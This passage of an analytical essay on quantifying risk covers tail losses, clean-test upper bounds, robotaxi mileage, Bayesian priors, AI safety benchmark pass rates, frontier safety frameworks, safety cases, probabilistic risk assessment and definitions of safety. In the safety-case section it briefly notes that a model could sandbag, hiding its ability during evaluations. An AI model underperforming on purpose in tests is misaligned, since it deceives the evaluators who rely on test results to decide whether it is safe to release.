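CVaR becomes infinite at the same value of *k* as the mean, because the worst 1% of outcomes includes the tail that makes the mean infinite. The average of a non-linear disutility becomes infinite at a higher *k*, such as *k* = 1.5 when deaths are raised to the power 1.5. VaR stays finite throughout, but only because it leaves out the losses beyond the cut-off. The F-N criterion line *F* = 1/*N* is itself a power law with *k* = 1, so a system that followed it with no upper limit on *N* would be just tolerable and have an infinite expected number of deaths.

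Real death tolls have a ceiling, so the true figures are finite, but they depend on the ceiling. For *k* = 1, capping the loss at one million gives a CVaR of about 1,020, and capping it at eight billion gives about 1,920. An error in *k* matters more, since CVaR in the table grows 36-fold as *k* falls from 2 to 1.1. Analysts have to estimate *k* from the largest losses on record, which are by definition few. They can always compute a finite mean and CVaR from their data, even when the true values are infinite. Thirty years of records from Fleet B would most likely give zero for both.

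## Risk when probabilities are poorly known

An assessor can make the same system look safe or dangerous by choosing which event to assign a probability to. Suppose an AI assistant gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of a million, and the conversations are independent. The chance of a seriously harmful answer in the next conversation is 0.0001 percent. If the assistant holds ten million conversations a day, it will give about ten such answers a day, and the chance of a day without any is *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

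The EU AI Act defines risk through the probability of harm without specifying the event to which the probability applies, so a provider can quote the chance per interaction while a regulator is thinking of the chance per year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this ambiguity with a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rains at some time on 40 percent of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. They are particularly concerned about small harms that build up. One social media post may barely affect a user's mental health, so an assessor who rates each post separately can call the platform low-risk even if a year of posts harms the user.

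Expected loss is the same whether the assessor starts from single conversations or from whole days. The expected number of harms is ten a day in both cases, because the expected harms from each conversation add up to the day's total. The choice of event matters when someone grades the probability by itself, as "remote" or "likely", before combining it with severity.

### What a clean test shows

A developer usually has to infer the failure rate from tests, and with a good system most tests find nothing. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

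$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass all *n* trials less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at ten million uses a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

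The true rate may be far below the bound. Gasiola and colleagues describe several figures that an assessor could report from the same clean record. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may report zero. A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of confidence, starts from a prior (the confidence held before the test) and arrives at a figure above zero. A cautious assessor can report an upper bound, and one who wants to spare companies needless regulation can report a lower bound. Gasiola and colleagues advise regulators to ask for several of these figures to guard against "risk hacking". If regulators accept the observed frequency, a provider has a reason to collect little data, since a harm that nobody has looked for has an observed frequency of zero. Using the upper bound gives the provider a reason to collect more data, since ten clean tests still leave an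 upper bound of 26 percent, even though the observed frequency is zero.

Adding up separate upper bounds overstates the total risk. Suppose a tester checks each of the 10,000 runs for 20 kinds of failure and finds none. The bound for each kind is 3/*n*, or 3,000 failures a day, so the 20 bounds sum to 60,000 a day. But because no run failed in any way, the bound for all kinds combined is also 3,000 a day, and the sum overstates it by a factor of 20.

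Tests are also rarely independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 prompts in 100 wordings each, and a model that handles one wording of a prompt handles them all, the tester has in effect run 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent. Testing on ordinary prompts, however many, also does not bound the failure rate under attack, because an attacker searches for the prompts that fail.

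### Robotaxi mileage

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. The benchmark was the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, gives the result as 275 million miles without a failure, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover the distance. Paddock said in Fortune (2016) that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Even without a death, that distance is too short to rule out a death rate 200 times the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release.

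Ten years later, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has roughly reached the target, though by carrying passengers rather than by testing before release. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. Whether those miles count as free of failure depends on what counts as a failure. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) describes the earliest, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up that also hit an empty Waymo. Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo, and in August 2026 a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas.

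The record through June includes no deaths for which the robotaxi was at fault, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. It includes two deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, regardless of fault, which gives an observed rate of 0.7 and an upper bound of 2.3, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Neither count is fairly comparable with the human rate, which is a national figure that includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting only at-fault deaths therefore makes the robotaxi look safer than it would on the national measure. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo makes it look more dangerous, because the national rate counts each death once, while one death in a five-car crash would appear in the records of all five cars. A fair benchmark is the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets.

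Waymo makes comparisons of that type for less extreme events, with much stronger evidence. Its figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The company made these calculations itself, but it used public crash reports that others can check. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rarer. Human drivers cause a crash with a serious injury or a death about once in five million miles, so 271 million miles are plenty to measure the rate of such crashes. That distance is barely enough for deaths, which happen about once in 90 million miles.

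The 3/*n* rule also treats all the miles as trials of one unchanging system. Waymo has updated its software and entered new cities along the way, so the early miles are weaker evidence about today's cars than the later ones. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, still defends the calculation. The contributor argues that assuming nothing changes gives the most favourable case, so a safety claim that fails even under that assumption is plainly too optimistic.

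### Uncertainty as a part of risk

The same number can deserve different degrees of trust depending on whether it is a bound from tests or a rate from a long record. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven includes this difference in his definition of risk, which is the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Probability is only one way of expressing that uncertainty. An assessor who gives a probability should also report the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. The knowledge is weak if, for example, the assumptions are crude, the data are scarce, experts disagree or nobody understands the process well. A probability of 0.001 drawn from 20 years of records and the same probability drawn from an untested model are therefore different descriptions of risk.

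In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) defines safety for systems that learn from data as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected loss from harm when its probability distribution is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, when that distribution is unknown or only partly known.

The definition leads him to criticise the usual way of training a model, which is to choose the model *h* with the lowest average loss over *m* examples:

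$$R_{\text{emp}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss from the model's error. The average approaches the true expected loss as *m* grows, but only if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. Even then, some regions of the input space may be so rare that the training set contains no examples from them, and the model's answers there depend on its built-in assumptions. Varshney also points out that a model for diagnosing patients may be used on only a handful of cases, so its actual losses can be much worse than the average. Varshney accepts minimising average loss for a model that decides how to compress video, because it handles billions of cases and none of its mistakes hurts anyone.

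Where errors do hurt people, Varshney recommends methods that engineers use to guard against unknowns. One is to let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Developers usually have it do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. He warns that distance from the boundary means little in a region without training data, and that cases with rare combinations of features should always go to a person. Another method is to add a safety margin, as engineers do for a bridge. The developer lists the possible conditions *θ*, calculates how far each model falls short of the best model for each condition, and picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest.

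Suppose a hospital must choose between two diagnostic models and does not know whether its patients resemble those in the training data.

| Error rate | Patients like the training data | Different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 15% |
| Model Y | 3% | 6% |
| Best possible model | 2% | 5% |

Model X can fall short of the best by 10 points and Model Y by only 1, so the margin rule selects Y. The hospital accepts a slightly higher error rate in the familiar case in exchange for protection against the unfamiliar one. Varshney acknowledges that such methods may reduce accuracy. His definition calls for less risk and less uncertainty, but it provides no way to weigh them against each other when, as here, the hospital can reduce one only by increasing the other.

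### The Bayesian reply

Some decision theorists hold that probability can capture all uncertainty, a view that Varshney mentions and sets aside. On this view, the hospital should state the probability *w* that its patients are different. The expected error rate is then 2 + 13*w* percent for X and 3 + 3*w* percent for Y, so the hospital should choose X if *w* is below 0.1 and Y if it is above. The margin rule selects Y even if *w* is one in a million, which is hard to defend. A hospital that declines to give a probability but chooses X is acting as if *w* were below 0.1.

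A Bayesian analysis can distinguish well-supported probabilities from shaky ones if it keeps the whole distribution over possible failure rates. For example, two robots might each have a 0.001 chance of failing at the next use. The first has a long record with that failure rate. The second is new and has a 10 percent chance of a design flaw that makes it fail once in 100 uses; without the flaw, it practically never fails. The expected loss from a single use is the same for both. Over 1,000 uses, both have one expected failure, but the old robot has a 37 percent chance of no failures, while the new one has a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of around ten. After 500 uses without a failure, the estimate for the new robot falls more than a hundredfold, while the estimate for the old one hardly changes. The analysis can therefore show how uncertain the failure rate is and how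 much it would be worth to learn more. An assessor who reports only the 0.001 leaves out most of this information.

The prior still has to be chosen. After 10,000 runs without a failure, someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely should expect about 1,000 failures in ten million uses. A different prior, which statisticians also recommend for a state of ignorance, gives about 500. This difference is tolerable because the runs provide some data, without which the estimate would depend entirely on the prior.

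Engineers have a good deal of evidence on which to base a prior for cars. The contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* and colleagues used such a prior to rework the RAND problem, asking how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have from the extensive precautions they take before putting a car on the road. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident that a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles and sees a 10 percent chance of a flaw that raises the rate to 10. After 27 million miles without a death, a tenth of the RAND figure, the chance of the flaw falls below 1 percent.

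But the result depends heavily on which possibilities the engineer left out of the prior. Suppose the engineer is instead 80 percent confident that the rate is 0.1 and gives a 10 percent chance each to a rate of 10 and a rate of 2, which is nearly double that of human drivers. The same 27 million miles make the rate of 10 very unlikely, but they leave a 7 percent chance that the rate is 2. A short record cannot rule out moderate flaws, and people easily forget to include them in the prior.

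For a new kind of AI system, the prior rests on much less evidence. Johnson (2018), in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, argues that when systems respond to novel situations with behaviour learned from old training data, engineers struggle to judge either the probability or the consequences of a failure. Touzet and colleagues add that advanced AI has little history, that outside researchers often lack access to the models, and that developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, which results from optimising billions of numbers. Two well-informed people can put the probability of the same disaster at 0.1 percent and 10 percent without either of them violating the rules of probability.

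The Bayesians seem right that every decision commits the decision maker to some probability, or at least to one side of a threshold such as the hospital's 10 percent. That does not make the stated number very informative to others. In practice, evaluators can use the Bayesian argument by finding the threshold and checking whether all the priors that informed people would defend fall on the same side of it, in which case nobody has to settle on a number.

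### Pass rates in AI safety benchmarks

Most published figures on the safety of AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 166, the main or only result is the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with a source such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

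Yu and colleagues object to calling a pass rate a probability of safe behaviour. A pass rate is an observed frequency on one set of prompts, usually reported without a confidence interval. The prompts are also narrow, since 170 of the benchmarks test for known failures with known triggers and only two look for unforeseen failures. A perfect score therefore gives no information about failures outside the set, however many prompts the set contains.

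One might expect critics of these numbers to give up on calculating risk. Yu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They want benchmark designers to use more of the safety engineer's formula, with calibrated probabilities, justified severities and a product of the two. As a start, they propose adjusting each failure rate for how often real users make that kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

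The example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 110 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 690 |
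| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 12,000 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 115,000 |

The refusal rates all lie between 0.8 and 1, but the estimated number of harmful answers differs by a factor of about 1,000. These figures are based on the paper's appendix. The table in the main text gives the last two categories each other's refusal rates and calibrated frequencies, and the discussion there repeats the mistake, giving violence a calibrated frequency of 0.0115. That cannot be right, because only 0.0079 of all requests concern violence.

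The adjustment assumes that the model refuses real users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may differ from what people type. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample. Risk also depends on the size of the loss, which frequency doesn't measure. Self-harm has the lowest figure in the table, but a single bad answer to a suicidal person may matter more than thousands of bad answers involving sexual content.

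To account for severity, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a mid-sized platform in a year. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6 percent on adversarial copyright prompts, a 1 percent share of such prompts among all requests, a 0.2 percent chance that a violation ends in court, 3.65 million requests a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. They stress that only the order of magnitude matters and that several factors are stand-ins. For example, the 1 percent is the share of requests that try to trick a model on any subject, not just copyright.

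One of the stand-ins, the 31,591 dollar award, probably makes even the order of magnitude of the expected liability wrong. Yu and colleagues chose this figure, an average taken on a logarithmic scale, to represent a typical award. An expected loss should be calculated from the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull far above the typical one. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the reported spread, the average award is about 400,000 dollars and the expected liability is about 180,000 dollars a year.

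The choice of event also matters when comparing chatbots. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots answer American teenagers in distress and estimated the possible harm in conversations about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated monthly burden of harm was 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because the researchers assigned it 59 percent of teenage users and Anthropic's model 3 percent. A parent choosing between the two needs the rate per conversation, while a health ministry deciding which company to approach first needs the monthly burden.

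### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The companies that build the largest models mostly decide what to release without estimating a probability of harm. They publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that, ideally, if a model reaches a given level on a measure of danger, its safeguards must reach a given level on a separate measure, and development or deployment stops until they do. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can carry out a complete cyberattack on a well-defended corporate network.

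This rule avoids the quantity that is hardest to estimate. Nobody knows how many people will try to build a biological weapon with the help of a chatbot, but testers can find out whether the chatbot helps with the difficult steps. With the rule, the company also knows what to do before any harm has occurred. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar "severity-first" procedure for regulators, who would sort systems by the severity of possible harm and estimate probabilities only for the most severe group. They note that the order matters. A regulator who sorted by probability first would select different systems, and could exclude one capable of causing a rare catastrophe before anyone had assessed how severe the harm would be.

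A judgment about probability still goes into the threshold. A company that requires safeguards at one level of ability but not at a lower one has judged that the lower level is unlikely enough to lead to disaster. Outsiders could check that judgment if the company stated the risk it tolerates in numbers. In December 2025, none of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* stated this risk as both a severity and a probability. Meta scored 22 percent for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16 percent and xAI 13 percent, and almost all the others scored below 10 percent. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, 34 percent.

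xAI and OpenAI specified levels of harm but not the probability at which they would become unacceptable. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1 percent for attempts to trick the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reserved the right to judge their safeguards by what competitors do, which ties the standard to the industry's behaviour and not to a level of harm. Companies revise these documents often, so the scores apply only to the versions in force at the time.

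A company that gives no probability is not necessarily being evasive. No test could confirm a figure such as "one in a million per year", and its false precision might mislead readers more than the missing number does. But this reasoning does not excuse the lack of a standard for safeguards, because testers can measure how often attacks succeed.

A safety case, another way to decide without a probability, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For AI models the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model is unable to cause the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model would not attempt it. Each form has specific grounds on which critics can challenge it. An argument from inability, for instance, fails if the model hid its ability during the tests (sandbagging). Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case does not estimate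 how likely or how severe the harm is, and is not meant to cover every route to it. They propose estimating likelihood and severity separately and using the estimate as evidence in the case.

### Estimates from pathways and experts

Engineers have lacked failure data before. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power. Analysts cannot wait for enough reactor meltdowns to estimate how often they happen, so they trace each sequence of events that could damage the core and combine the probabilities of the steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method does not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network in that way. New releases and fine-tuning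 change the system under study, and a capable model may cause failures through sequences of events that the analyst did not include.

In one method, assessors begin with the system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and work out how each could lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in bands about a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. According to Yu and colleagues, the likelihood bands run from 10<sup>−1</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup>. A workbook then combines the entries into a report card.

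Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty better than a point estimate, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If a pathway has four steps and the band for each spans a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 10,000. Testing also cannot confirm the lowest bands, because by the 3/*n* rule a bound of 10<sup>−12</sup> would require three trillion trials without a failure. An assessor can still use the calculation to find, for example, which step contributes most to the uncertainty, or whether one pathway is more dangerous than another under all plausible figures.

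Where records are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each step through structured expert elicitation. Usually, analysts question several experts separately, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and test the experts on questions with known answers to see how far to trust their ranges. Touzet and colleagues insist that the questions follow a detailed scenario, so that experts judge one step at a time rather than "AI risk" as a whole, and that the analysts model the links between steps, because one trick may defeat two safeguards just as one flood can disable a system and its backup. Analysts would then use test results and incidents to update the estimates.

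Experts who answer checkable questions well may still answer poorly about events without precedent, and experts may agree only because they have read the same few papers. Some researchers reject probabilistic assessment for AI altogether, arguing that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software, not from components that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that reactors and aircraft also operate among people and institutions. Engineers in those fields know their estimates are incomplete. They use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the main contributors to risk, then add safety factors.

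Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. For AI, they suggest that developers should model the risks, independent experts should audit the models, and regulators should compare the results with a tolerance fixed in advance. They leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers.

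## Safety as zero risk and as tolerable risk

A regulator who compares a system's risk with a tolerance fixed in advance assumes that a safe system can still carry some risk. Some critics think engineers instead take safety to mean the absence of all risk. Outsiders' descriptions of engineers are not always reliable. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) disputes a different description, the "Safety-I" that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel attributes to her profession. After 40 years in the field, she finds little or no resemblance between it and anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The claim about zero risk is easier to check because engineers publish their definitions of safety.

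Two well-known definitions of safety read as absolute. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Leveson's textbook *Safeware* (1995) defines it as freedom from accidents or losses. The military definition excludes even the potential for harm. A truck that runs for 20 years without an accident meets Leveson's definition but fails the military one, because its fuel could have burned at any time.

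The military standard does not require anyone to build such a truck, however. It requires engineers to grade each hazard by severity and probability, and an official to accept whatever risk remains. Higher risks must be accepted by a more senior official. Engineers therefore work toward safety as the standard defines it, but they may stop once the appropriate official accepts the remaining risk.

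Most other standards define safety by how much risk may remain. Guide 51 defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means risk that is unacceptable in its context under society's moral concepts. The UN's aviation body, ICAO, defines safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", according to training slides from the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers generally accept this relative notion of safety. The paper notes that safety standards refer to a probability of harm, which suggests that engineers know complex systems will sometimes fail.

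Writers sometimes leave out the word "unacceptable" when they define safety. Flehmig and colleagues write that safety is "formally defined as the freedom from risk" and cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. That report builds on the standard IEC 61508, which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so Flehmig and colleagues probably dropped the adjective when paraphrasing. Their argument doesn't depend on zero risk, since their case study compares two designs for a hydrogen fuelling system, both of which can fail.

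A relative definition of safety has to specify who decides what is acceptable. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the developer's safety case. Koopman and Widen note that this gives the writers of the safety case latitude to define "safe" themselves. AI researchers have even less guidance. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* lists four things that calling an AI system safe could mean: it does no harm, it does more good than harm, it does less harm than the system it replaces, or it has the potential to do less harm in future. Almost any system would count as safe under the last definition if its developer promised improvements.

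### The argument from ordinary use

The argument for the absolute concept starts from ordinary use, in which a thing that may harm you is not safe. Since any real system may harm you, no real system is safe. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman accepts this conclusion in *Risk Words You Can't Use* (2005), a column for industrial hygienists in The Synergist. He advises them never to call anything "safe", though they may call it safer than something else.

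The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson agrees that in everyday speech "safety" often means absolute safety. In *Safety Engineering*, he describes this as certainty that no harm will occur, an ideal that engineers can approach but never reach. They can, however, achieve relative safety, in which harm is unlikely but still possible. He considers both concepts useful and thinks that failing to distinguish them causes many misunderstandings between experts and the public.

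But in everyday speech, people also call lifts, bridges and scheduled flights safe. They therefore accept three statements that can't all be true: something that may harm you is not safe, every real system may harm you, and some real systems are safe. Hansson titled a 2012 paper *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept*, and the trade magazine Process Industry Informer quotes its statement that many central terms in safety research need clarifying.

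One reply is that the argument works only if "may" changes its meaning between the premises. Someone who says that a ladder isn't safe because it may slip means that slipping is likely enough to worry about, whereas someone who says that any real system may harm you means only that harm is possible. If "may" means only "possible" in both premises, the first is false as people ordinarily use the word "safe", because no lift would count as safe. If it means "likely enough to worry about" in both, the second is false, because harm from most lifts isn't that likely.

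Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, studied how people use these words in everyday language. Their abstract, reprinted in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015), reports that "safe" often appears in the comparative, which they take as evidence against an all-or-nothing concept. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a comparative can also describe how close something is to an absolute state. For example, people say that one glass is emptier than another, although an empty glass has nothing in it.

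### Choosing between two unsafe systems

Suppose a warehouse must buy one of two robots. Robot X has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing a worker, and Robot Y has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Neither is safe under the absolute concept, so it gives the buyer no reason to prefer Y.

The relative concept helps the buyer choose only if the limit falls between the two robots' risks. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, Y is safe and X is not. With a limit of 1 in 500 both are safe, and with a limit of 1 in a million neither is, so in those cases the buyer learns no more than from the absolute concept. Comparing the two risks settles the choice in every case, because Y is 100 times safer. The limit is useful for deciding whether to buy a robot at all.

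People can easily confuse a yes-or-no verdict on safety with a claim of zero risk. *Safety is our Top Priority?*, by the certification company DNV, describes one conception of safety as "an absolute state, which one either has or does not have". A system that meets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 is safe in this sense but still carries some risk. This conception also makes sense of an airline's claim that safety comes first, since the airline can require every flight to meet the limit and then compete on price and speed.

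The absolute concept of safety is more useful for single hazards than for whole systems. A factory that stops using chlorine has no risk of a chlorine leak. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, calls this inherently safe design and notes that engineers recommend trying it before enclosing or controlling the dangerous substance. A buyer who checks only whether X and Y meet the limit may never ask whether people and robots need to share the floor. Separating them would remove the collision hazard, though someone would still have to enter the robots' area for repairs.

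The comparison of X and Y also assumes both probabilities are known. Hansson, like Varshney, thinks engineers must also guard against dangers whose probability they don't know. His examples include how people respond to a new design. Drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, using up some of the added safety. If workers step closer to Robot Y because it seems gentle, the estimate of 1 in 100,000 no longer holds.

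### Zero as a goal

An organisation can aim for zero deaths without claiming that zero is attainable. *Risk Management* (2009), an essay that follows up a seminar at Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, asks why some institutions say they pursue zero risk when they know it is impossible. One answer is that a goal can guide work even if the work never reaches it. The British accident-prevention charity RoSPA holds in *Safety*, its guide to the core concepts, that accidents are not inevitable even though risk is, because proportionate measures could easily prevent most of them.

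Sweden's parliament adopted the best-known such goal, Vision Zero, in 1997. Its long-term aim is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic, but it does not aim to prevent every collision. Swedish engineers assume that drivers will make mistakes, so they try to make those mistakes survivable. On many rural roads they put a barrier between the two directions of traffic and gave each direction in turn a second lane for overtaking, which cut deaths on those roads by around 80 percent. They also built roundabouts, where cars collide at lower speeds and less dangerous angles than at crossroads.

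Swedish road deaths fell by 59 percent, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019. The goal of zero deaths can't account for all of the decline. Deaths fell by about half over the same period in Britain, which set percentage targets instead, and cars became safer everywhere.

Planners who follow Vision Zero and planners who minimize expected loss often choose the same next project. If they could fund only one, both would choose a barrier expected to save four lives over a roundabout expected to save one. They disagree once saving another life would cost more than the official value of preventing a death. A cost-benefit analyst would then stop and call the remaining deaths acceptable, whereas a Vision Zero planner, even one without the money to continue, would record them as work still to do. The analyst can reply that hospitals might save more people with the same money, an objection that the goal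 of zero road deaths does not address.

One argument for a target of zero workplace injuries is that it motivates workers. Emmit Nelson, who chaired an American construction-industry task force on zero accidents, imagined a company of 100 workers that had five serious injuries one year and set a target of two for the next. He argued that on January 1, each of the 100 workers may think that an injury to them would be within the target. A target of zero removes that excuse, but it also gives managers a reason not to record injuries. Some doctors object that a target of zero hospital infections makes it harder to explain to patients that an operation can be worth the risk of infection.

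### Zero as a proven property

Some AI researchers want mathematical proof that a system will not cause harm. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove, in a form others could check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. If a violation cannot be proved impossible, the guarantee can instead be an upper limit on its probability.

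For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that it never moves faster than a crawl within two metres of a person. The world model might include the assumption that the robot's sensors detect anyone within three metres in a tenth of a second. Unlike testing, a proof would then cover every situation in the model, including ones no tester would think of.

The proof excludes failure only within the model. If a worker stands behind a roll of reflective film and the sensors miss them, the robot may still hit the worker even though the theorem is true. The specification can also omit a harm, such as a load falling from a slow-moving robot. A well-known example of such a gap comes from Wi-Fi security. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected network kept the encryption key secret, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection by making a device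 install the same key twice. Their attack did not contradict the proofs, which did not model how a device installs a key.

Developers can make the model more cautious, for example by assuming that the sensors miss one person in 1,000, but then the guarantee depends on that figure. In general, if *q* is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, *ε* is the proven limit on harm and *h* is the probability of harm when the model is wrong, the overall probability of harm is at most

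$$(1-q)\,\varepsilon + q\,h$$

A proof may limit the chance of harm to one in a billion per year, assuming its model is correct. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the proven limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which the proof doesn't cover.

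In *Safe Design*, Hansson gives the example of a builder who presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and he doubts that any calculation can correct for its own possible error. The *Titanic*'s owners believed it was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

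A defender of expected loss can agree that the ship should carry lifeboats. If the figures above also apply to the ship, the true risk of sinking is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and the lifeboats cost about 100,000 dollars per life saved. Even if the chance of an error in the analysis is 1 in 5,000, they cost about 5 million dollars per life saved, less than the 9.4 million the US Department of Transportation was willing to spend. So the builder's mistake was to treat the model's output as the probability of sinking. But Hansson is right that the detailed analysis does little to settle the matter, because the decision depends on a rough guess about how often such analyses are wrong.

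### How regulators fix a tolerable level

When zero risk can't be achieved, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Open University teaching material on risk gives this responsibility to society as a whole, with no group in a privileged position. It describes some risks as high enough to be plainly unacceptable and others as low enough to be negligible, with most of the debate about those in between.

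Britain's Health and Safety Executive put numbers on these regions, as yearly risks of death to one person.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figures are guidelines, and the upper limit for workers is high. A worker exposed to that level of risk for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job. Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from the rule for the middle region, under which an employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a machine guard costs 30,000 pounds and would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths. If preventing a death is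 worth 2 million pounds, the benefit is 20,000 pounds, and the guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British rule would probably still require it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

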